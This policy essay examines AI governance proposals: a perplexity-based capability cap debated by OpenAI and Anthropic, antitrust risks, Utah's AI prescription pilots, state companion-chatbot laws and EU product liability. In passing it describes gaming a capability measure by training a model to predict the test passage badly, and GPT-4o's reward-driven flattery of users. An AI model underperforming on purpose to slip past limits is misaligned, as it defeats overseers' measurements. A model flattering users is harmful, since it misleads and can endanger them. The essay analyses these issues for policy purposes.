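On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get".

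Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct next words has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that companies could not go below without showing adequate safeguards.

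The measure gives a single number, which a developer can calculate without recruiting testers or designing new tasks. Unlike a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, it can continue to distinguish between models as they improve.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with others, so he was not rejecting the idea of a limit. But he made three objections to the yardstick:

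- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** Two models could predict text equally well, for example, and one could still be far better at planning a long task or using software.
- **It is easy to game.** A company could, for instance, train a model to predict the test passage badly without making it less useful.
- **It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.** In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. This can make the model more capable without improving its prediction of text, so a company near the limit would have a reason to rely on it more.

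The last objection matters for consumers because OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update came from this kind of training, and users' approval had become part of the reward. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage companies to put more effort into a method that can teach a model to please people in ways that harm them.

Comparing companies would also require testing their models on the same text. OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence", published in November, tracks the company's progress by measuring how well its models predict the company's code. Rivals can't repeat that test without the code. If everyone used a public text instead, models might have seen it in training, as with old benchmark questions.

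Neither company is a neutral judge of the measure, because each would benefit from one that restricts its rivals first. Kaplan's objections have merit whatever his motive. Even with a perfect measure, companies would know only when they had to show adequate safeguards, and they would still need to agree on what counts as adequate.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers may then pay more or get worse products. An agreement between AI companies to hold back their best models could look like such a restriction, even if they made it for safety reasons. In the race game, two firms that agree to wait each earn 10 instead of 6. A court would see rivals earning more by keeping a product off the market, and would have to ask whether the danger to the public justified the agreement.

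On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown"). Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because several executives can reach the same opinion independently. Messages in which they exchanged promises about release dates would be much stronger evidence.

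OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the subscribers sued. Antitrust law did not prevent that decision, because a company may hold back its own product for its own reasons. The perplexity proposal is legally riskier because it would work only if competitors agreed on a limit. White House support would not automatically protect those competitors.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Their positions are easier to reconcile if they are referring to different kinds of safety work. Two companies can warn each other about a newly discovered fault without limiting what either sells, but an agreement to cap capabilities would restrict their products.

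In "AI & Antitrust", which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who were asked about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect useful cooperation, but companies might also use it to hide an agreement that mainly protected their profits. Guidance would avoid that danger by explaining which kinds of cooperation regulators consider acceptable. But it would not bind the courts or stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September lawsuit.

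## Utah's prescription pilots and permission in stages

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when a model is ready. In Utah, a company that wants its AI to do work reserved for licensed professionals must first agree terms with the state. The state gives permission for one product and one task, then loosens its supervision as the evidence grows. Such a programme is usually called a regulatory sandbox.

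The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates the agreements. The agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also has to sign them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside clinicians review each medical proposal, and officials get a demonstration version they can try to break, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

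### What Utah relaxes and what it asks in return

Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, signed the first agreement on prescriptions in October 2025 and began the pilot in January 2026. Its system issues 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Division promises not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against the renewal service while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. The office has told the public that the licensing standards for these professionals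 are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Injured patients can still sue, because the agreement waives none of their legal remedies.

In return, Doctronic has to verify each patient's identity, compare a photograph of the old label or bottle with a national prescription database, and ask about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system must pass complicated cases to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to a physician.

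Every month Doctronic reports how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of. The office's rules are stricter for pilots that start new treatments. A company running one must report a severe event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

The permission lasts 12 months, and the office can extend it up to twice, by a year each time. Either side can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. The state can therefore stop an unsafe service without first proving in court that the product is defective.

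### The acne pilot

Nolla Health began the second kind of pilot on 5 October 2026. Its AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and issues new prescriptions, which the company calls a first in the United States (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face in different lighting. They then check in weekly, and those who do not improve go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

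The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Automatic rules called hard stops block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

By Bruce's account, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would extend it to about the 600th. The office's published description is stricter at the start, with two independent physicians required to approve each prescription. Under that description, a pilot can advance only after at least 95% agreement with no missed hard stops "across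 hundreds of cases", and the final check is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. Nolla may advertise products to its patients if it labels the advertisements and discloses who is paying, but Doctronic's agreement bans any use of patients' data for advertising.

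### Results from the renewal pilot

A third company, Legion Health, has permission to renew psychiatric prescriptions. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* gives the agreement rates the company has to reach.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew nearly 200 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start acne treatment |
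| Review before issue | First 250 patients, under the original terms | First 250 renewals | First 100 patients |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 renewals | Up to about the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | Random monthly checks | Weekly or monthly samples |
| Required agreement with physicians | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

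Doctronic's original terms would have let the AI complete the first stage mostly on safer drugs, though its drug list runs from vitamin D to blood thinners. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will have to approve more than 2,000 prescriptions before the whole list advances. The office also removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

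In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

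The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician approved 91 and questioned nine, and the second approved about six of the nine. Nobody reviewed the 91 approvals again, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. Neither 91% nor the combined rate of about 97% would meet Legion's 98% requirement, although a request for more information does not mean the renewal was dangerous.

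The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the AI too cautious in 31% of them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doctronic's own physicians made all these judgements, based on a small sample, and the office has begun an independent review. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Nolla's pilot began only in October 2026, and no results appear to be public yet.

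### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

Suppose that physicians check 100 of Nolla's prescriptions and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

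p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The last column below shows how often a clean result would occur if the AI in fact made one serious error per 1,000 cases.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

One hundred clean cases would therefore rule out a very bad system but not a moderately dangerous one. After 500 clean cases, an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not have gone unnoticed. In a service with a million patients, that error would harm up to 1,000 people.

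There is a bigger gap in the evidence on unusual patients. If one patient in 100 has a rare combination of conditions, 500 cases will include about five such patients. Even if all five cases are clean, the upper bound for that group is 45%. Hard stops exclude groups that doctors already know are at risk, but they cannot protect against dangers that nobody has thought of.

The cases may not be independent either. Doctronic reports that many patients return for a second or third prescription. Since its stages now count prescriptions, 250 of them could come from 100 people, and the AI might repeat the same mistake or the same correct answer for each person. Physicians who judge the AI by the information it collected can also miss whatever it failed to ask. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's AI should be required to have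 access to patients' existing health records. Such access would reduce this problem.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the AI that produced it. If Doctronic tunes its system to refer fewer patients to physicians, the system will approve some renewals it used to consider doubtful, and the old agreement rate won't apply to them. Doctronic's agreement provides for continuous improvement, but the original stages count patients from the start of the pilot, not the latest update. A new round of review after each significant change would fix this, but it would slow updates.

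The sampling used later on catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. If ten of 10,000 renewals contain a serious error, a 10% sample has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. Finding the errors that sampling misses depends on reports from patients and pharmacists.

### Why the pilots did not wait for a standard

Utah's officials had a much smaller problem than the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. The officials needed a test for one company's product, on a fixed list of drugs, and they could compare its decisions with physicians' decisions. A company can propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the Division have to approve them and publish them in the agreement.

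The pilots borrow older standards. Physicians apply the accepted standard of care, and Doctronic's identity checks follow a NIST specification. Doctors had spent decades working out what a prescriber should ask before renewing a blood pressure drug, but there is no comparable agreement on how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager.

Physician review is an imperfect measure, since Doctronic's reviewers often disagreed with each other. Results from negotiated tests are also hard to compare. A buyer cannot tell whether Legion's 98% reflects a safer product than Nolla's 95%, because the tasks differ and one group of physicians may have been stricter. A shared standard would still be useful once several companies offer the same service.

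The stages also change companies' incentive to race. A company that skips the physicians' review loses its permission, and its rivals need their own agreements before they can sell the same service in Utah. Those rivals can learn from Doctronic's published results without having to move as hastily as it did.

### Patients carry the risk of the trial

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on physicians' licences, objected strongly to the Doctronic pilot. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot, but the board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

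The risk to patients varies by stage. When physicians approve each prescription in advance, a patient has roughly the same protection as in an ordinary remote consultation. In the second stage, a physician may find an error only after the patient has started taking the drug. An error with an acne cream would probably irritate the skin, but one with a blood thinner could cause a haemorrhage.

Refusing the trial has risks too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may be in more danger than one whose renewal came from software. The AI should be compared with the care these patients would otherwise get, as Yoo argues for AI in general. The pilot's agreement rates do not do this, because they compare the AI with a physician rather than with a missed renewal.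 The service may also fail to reach some of the people who most need it. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) warns that it could exclude patients who are less comfortable with technology.

### A regulator that wants to attract companies

The office's official aims include protecting the public and fostering innovation. Until May 2026, one purpose listed in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024) was to "encourage development" of AI in the state. The wording is now "encourage responsible deployment". That is an improvement, but the office still has a reason to want its pilots to succeed.

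Oskowitz said that Doctronic chose Utah partly because it was friendly to technology. Arizona and Texas also have sandboxes, and Wyoming is preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. A company could take its proposal to whichever state requires the fewest checks, and states could then compete by requiring fewer. Utah tightened the Doctronic terms after the pilot began, which is evidence against this so far. The Division's power to refuse to sign an agreement and the publication of the agreements also help prevent it.

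### The EU's sandboxes

Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with others. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company develops and tests its system there for a limited time before putting it on the market, following a plan agreed with the authorities. Some tests can take place in real-world conditions.

Utah sets a rule aside so that a company can serve paying customers and the state can find out whether the rule still makes sense. The EU's sandboxes mainly help a company comply with rules that stay in place. Authorities will not fine a company under the AI Act if it follows the sandbox plan and their guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage. At the end, the company receives a report that can speed up the assessment of its product.

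The sandboxes are due four months before the first high-risk rules apply. If the accuracy standard is still missing by then, officials could at least tell a lender in the sandbox which tests they expect. But officials in different countries might give different advice, which a harmonised standard should prevent.

### Products that reach millions at once

Utah's method depends on a narrow task and a slow start. A physician can review 100 acne prescriptions, but nobody can review every conversation with a general chatbot, and many of those conversations have no agreed right answer to check the chatbot's responses against.

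Developers can still release a chatbot in stages by limiting who gets it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but they also need to test the right thing. OpenAI tested whether users liked its flattering GPT-4o update, whereas Utah's physicians judge whether the AI's decision was medically right.

Even a better test could miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of finding no such harm, yet among 500 million users the same fault would harm 5,000 people. A larger trial would be more likely to reveal the fault, but it would also expose more people to it before anyone knew.

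## Chatbot laws that require safety features

A trial can miss a rare harm, so some US states now require certain chatbots to have specific safety features, even if nobody has shown that the product is dangerous. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on "companion" chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California's was the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

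### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) on 13 October 2025. The law covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes some game characters and voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

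A company that offers a companion chatbot to Californians has to:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- publish details of that protocol;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

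If the company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, whether or not the user is likely to be misled. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, the company must remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. But the law does not require companies to find out how old their users are, so a company may have fewer duties if it never asks.

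From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many times they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

### Adam's Law

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), on the day he signed SB 243. *AB 1064* would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit interactions with them, but it left the choice of safeguards to the company.

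In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and take reasonable steps to reduce any risks it finds. The company must also describe its tests and list the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no tests of its own.

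This duty depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which the law defines as an update that "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. OpenAI expected its flattering GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so under this definition it might have decided no new assessment was necessary.

Adam's Law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including claiming to have emotions, discouraging a child from taking breaks, and using flattery out of proportion to the context. The item on flattery covers sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's release checks specifically measured in April 2025.

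If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's final text lets them choose the crisis line instead.

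The law deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so children could go six months without the compulsory break reminders.

### Colorado's HB 26-1263

Colorado's chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as its law on automated decisions. It applies to publicly accessible AI that primarily simulates human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Unlike California's definition, Colorado's does not mention social needs or a continuing relationship.

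| | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 | Colorado, HB 26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra duties only if the company knows the user is a minor | Use age data from the device or app store, or protect every user as a child | Estimate users' ages |
| AI notice | When users might be misled, and always for known minors | Repeated, in language a child can understand | For all users |
| Time spent | Break reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes the limits | No points or rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting |
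| Report or audit | Yearly report to the suicide prevention office | Independent audits | Yearly report to the attorney general |
| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured by a violation | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf | None mentioned in the legislature's summary |

Colorado also prohibits companies from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers.

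The act does not require Colorado's attorney general to write rules, but he says he decided that companies needed clearer instructions. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law would require a permanent on-screen notice for minors, in type at least as large as the largest text on the interface. Adults would get a notice at the start of their first conversation each day, and then either every three hours or permanently. The attorney general revised the draft in October, so the final requirements may differ.

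Colorado's draft also closes a loophole in three-hour reminders. Under SB 243, a company could argue that it need not remind a teenager who splits four hours of chatting into two sessions. The draft counts exchanges across several chats as one continuous interaction and disregards temporary pauses.

### A confidant, a game character and a toy

A student who uses a general assistant for homework might begin telling it about her loneliness. California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so an assistant that remembers her and responds warmly is probably covered even if its maker advertises it for work. The maker might claim the exclusion for productivity tools, but that applies only to bots used for nothing else. Colorado's definition covers the assistant more clearly. Some of the act's exemptions depend on whether a service is designed to simulate emotional companionship, and under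 the draft, failure to address sycophancy would count as evidence of such a design.

California's law excludes game characters only if they keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, among other subjects. It could therefore cover an AI soldier in a war game who talks to the player about his grief for a dead friend, even though that grief is part of the story. Colorado's draft would probably exempt the soldier, because it allows dialogue that is directly relevant to the story. It would be less likely to exempt a dating game that consists almost entirely of a conversation with one chatbot.

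California's law probably covers a talking toy bear that remembers a four-year-old's name and says it missed her. The law excludes stand-alone voice assistants only if they do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. Under Adam's Law, the bear's maker would also have to take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to have feelings. Colorado includes spoken conversation, and its draft requires products without screens to play a notice louder than the conversation. A four-year-old may not understand a notice that the bear is artificial intelligence.

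### What the designer has to decide

| Feature | Decision before release | Evidence that it works | Test named in the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Wording, position and frequency | Users understand it and rely on the chatbot less | No pass mark; Colorado's draft considers tests of users' understanding for audio notices |
| Breaks and time limits | What counts as a session, and how to handle a conversation in progress | Less harmful overuse, without users moving to a riskier chatbot | None |
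| Age check | Which data to use, and how to treat uncertain results | Few missed minors and few adults wrongly treated as minors | Colorado's draft accepts the ISO/IEC 27566 framework, among other methods |
| Crisis protocol | What triggers it, and what happens next | Few missed crises, and more people getting help | Colorado's draft names clinical scales for measuring risk, but no test of the response |
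| Limits on sexual or emotionally dependent talk | Where to draw the line | Few failures in long, realistic conversations | Colorado's draft looks for realistic tests, but sets no pass mark |

California will also require companies to test their controls with children and parents by January 2028, and every two years after that. The tests must show whether people can find and use the safety features, but a time limit that parents can easily find may still not help the child.

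Evidence on the benefits of these requirements is harder to get. In its analysis of a related 2026 bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the full effects of children using chatbots in place of human connection are unknown, and that many studies call for more research. The studies it describes suggest that these chatbots are addictive, which is a reason for concern, but they do not show that a reminder every three hours reduces the problem.

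A company could test the effects of reminding people that a chatbot is not a person by randomly assigning consenting users to get reminders every hour, every three hours or not at all. It would then compare the groups' chatbot use, sleep and contact with friends several weeks later. Counting how many people close the app after a reminder would not be enough, since they might open a different one. Researchers would also need to look for harm, because repeated reminders might upset a lonely user.

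### Measuring age checks and crisis referrals

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are minors, and its age check correctly classifies 90% of both minors and adults. It will identify 900 minors and miss 100, but it will flag 900 adults as minors. Half the people sent to the children's version will therefore be adults. The company could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that someone is a minor, but it would then miss more minors.

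Colorado's draft requires age checks to have accuracy "in line with industry standard rates" but gives no figure. If every company's age check is poor, a poor one could meet that requirement. But the draft would not let a company conclude from an uncertain result that someone is an adult.

The number of crisis referrals in California's yearly reports will be even harder to interpret. For example, two chatbots might each have a million users, of whom 1,000 are at risk of suicide. If the first detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it makes 10,890 referrals, of which 900 are for people at risk. If the second detects half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it makes 1,499 referrals, of which 500 are for people at risk. From the totals alone, a reader could not tell whether the first company had better detection, more false alarms or more users in distress, or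 whether anyone called the crisis line.

Both states require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Colorado's draft gives examples, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and one question from a common depression questionnaire. These tools were designed for people answering set questions, so a company whose chatbot infers risk from a rambling conversation would need to check the chatbot's results against clinicians' judgements of the same conversations.

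The company would also have to test what the chatbot does after it first gives a crisis number. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as GPT-4o's did, so a useful test would continue for many more exchanges to see whether the chatbot returns to the dangerous subject.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

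The inquiry could give the FTC access to internal test results that the companies do not publish, but it does not require them to add any feature. The FTC would need to bring a case or make a rule to impose such a requirement.

OpenAI and Meta announced new protections for teenagers that same month, before California passed its law, as Fortune (2025) reported. The protections included parental controls from OpenAI and a block on Meta's chatbots discussing self-harm with teenagers. Companies can therefore add safeguards before a law binds their rivals, but because OpenAI was also facing the Raine family's lawsuit, the timing does not show which form of pressure worked.

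### Privacy, speech and cost

Age checks can require every user to give up some privacy to protect children. Colorado's draft limits this by prohibiting companies from using age-check data for other purposes and from making government identification the only option. It also accepts cryptographic methods that can prove a user is an adult without revealing anything else. But companies would have to reconsider a user's age if, for example, she often talks about high school. Unlike a one-time check, this would require them to continually analyse private conversations.

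Parental alerts create a similar conflict, because an alert could save a child's life or tell an abusive parent what the child has been saying. Adam's Law makes an exception if notifying the parent would risk serious harm, but the company may have to judge that risk from the conversation alone.

Some of the requirements could also be challenged on free speech grounds. A required notice that a chatbot is AI is easier to defend than a limit on what the chatbot may say about emotional support, because the notice is brief and factual. Digital rights groups objected to a social media law that Newsom signed on the same day, which they said would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Chatbot laws could have the same effect if cautious companies make their chatbots refuse to discuss difficult subjects with teenagers. California addresses this by stating that chatbots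 may still give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Colorado's act states that it does not authorise content moderation that would violate the US Constitution, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a violation.

Smaller companies worry more about cost. Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. The draft considers a company's size and resources when judging its age checks, which helps start-ups but could leave a child with weaker protection on a small app than on ChatGPT. California reduces paperwork by letting a company use one risk assessment for several comparable chatbots, which saves money without lowering protection.

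### Can a company comply without helping?

*Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents who campaigned for stronger rules in the state objected to the terms "technically feasible measures" and "reasonable measures" because they feared the wording left too much to the companies. A company could, for instance, install a filter that blocks a few explicit words and claim that nothing better was feasible.

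The August draft makes that defence harder. In deciding what is feasible, the state would consider whether other companies already use a comparable safeguard, and whether the company could have changed the chatbot substantially or not released it. It would also consider whether the company tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether those safeguards still worked after updates. These are only factors to weigh, so a company would not know in advance how many failures the state would accept, although a fixed list of banned phrases would be easier to evade.

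Features that are easy to verify, such as a permanent notice that the chatbot is software, may do little for a teenager who already knows this. A regulator can check for the notice in a minute, but checking whether a chatbot fosters emotional dependence could take weeks of conversation. Companies and regulators may therefore both focus too much on the notice.

### Does a common rule remove the competitive penalty?

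A chatbot company that limits teenagers to two hours a day may lose them to a rival that does not. If the law imposes the same limit on both, neither gains an advantage by dropping it. This may be one reason OpenAI supported Adam's Law. Lecher reports that the company said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". A large company may also support such a law because it can afford audits more easily than smaller competitors can.

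The rule works only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. In the race game, a firm gains 2 by releasing early, whatever its rival does. If skipping a required safeguard brings the same gain and regulators catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 to make compliance the better choice. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) projects that the act will create only minimal work for the state, which suggests that officials do not plan many inspections. Private lawsuits under California's law can add pressure, but a user has to show an injury, and it is hard to prove that a missing reminder caused one.

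Users can also move to products that the law does not reach. A teenager might switch to a small foreign app that ignores California's rules, or run an open-weight model on a home computer. A company can also avoid most of the duties in Adam's Law by excluding children, if it follows the age-check rules. This would protect children if the checks worked well, but any who got past them would be using a product whose maker did not have to assess the risks to children.

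Companies that comply can still compete by providing the least protection the law allows. Colorado's draft partly addresses this by treating other companies' safeguards as evidence of what is feasible. Once one company shows that a protection works, its rivals will find it harder to justify leaving it out. Under OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, a rival's weaker safeguards can become a reason for OpenAI to relax its own.

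## Product liability in the EU and outside verification in US states

The chatbot laws in California and Colorado require specific product features. Lawmakers can also leave the design to developers and give them other reasons to be careful. Product liability makes a company pay the people its product injures. With outside verification, independent experts check a company's safety work and report on it. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, and Illinois and California passed laws on outside verification in 2026.

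### Software as a product

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. But it was unclear whether a program with no physical form, such as a chatbot, counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) covers software, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's own servers (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial update after that date can bring them under the new ones.

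Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so the directive would not help someone whose loan application a bank's software wrongly rejects. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it on 11 February 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*.

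Chatbots raise a further problem because, according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. A publisher is therefore not liable under these rules for bad advice in an e-book. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its maker could argue that the answer was only information, and the user could reply that the software that composed it was defective. The user's argument seems stronger, since the software generates the answer, but the courts will have to decide.

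A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects it. A product does not become defective merely because its maker releases a better one. Without this rule, each new version of Claude Opus could make the previous one defective within weeks.

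A toaster manufacturer can usually escape liability for a fault that arose after the toaster left its control. A software company often keeps control for years because it can still send updates. It is liable if an update makes the product unsafe, or if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. These rules could cover an update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, if it caused a type of harm that the directive recognises.

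### An injured user's claim

Suppose that in 2029 a man with diabetes uses an app that reads his blood sugar and recommends insulin doses. After an update, the app recommends nine units instead of the correct five. He faints, breaks his wrist and loses six weeks' pay. To win compensation from the app's maker, he has to establish three things.

| He must show | The directive helps him because | The company might reply |
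|---|---|---|
| Damage | It covers the injury and the resulting loss of pay | He ignored a warning, so it should pay less |
| A defect | The court can order the company to disclose evidence, and sometimes presumes a defect | Some errors are unavoidable |
| A causal link | The court presumes one if this kind of harm typically follows from the defect | He entered the wrong meal |

To obtain the company's records, he first has to show that his claim is plausible, for example with the app's log of the dose and the hospital's report. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the app was defective if the company withholds evidence it should disclose, if the app obviously malfunctioned, or if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.

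The records might show that, in the company's tests, the updated app recommended a dangerously high dose in two of every 1,000 cases, compared with one in 1,000 before the update. The AI Act's rules for AI in medical devices should apply by 2029, and they would require the app to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". If a harmonised standard set a limit of one dangerous dose per 1,000 cases and specified how to measure it, the claimant could point out that the app had exceeded the limit. This would not automatically break the law, because harmonised standards are voluntary, but the company would have to explain why its own measure of accuracy was good enough.

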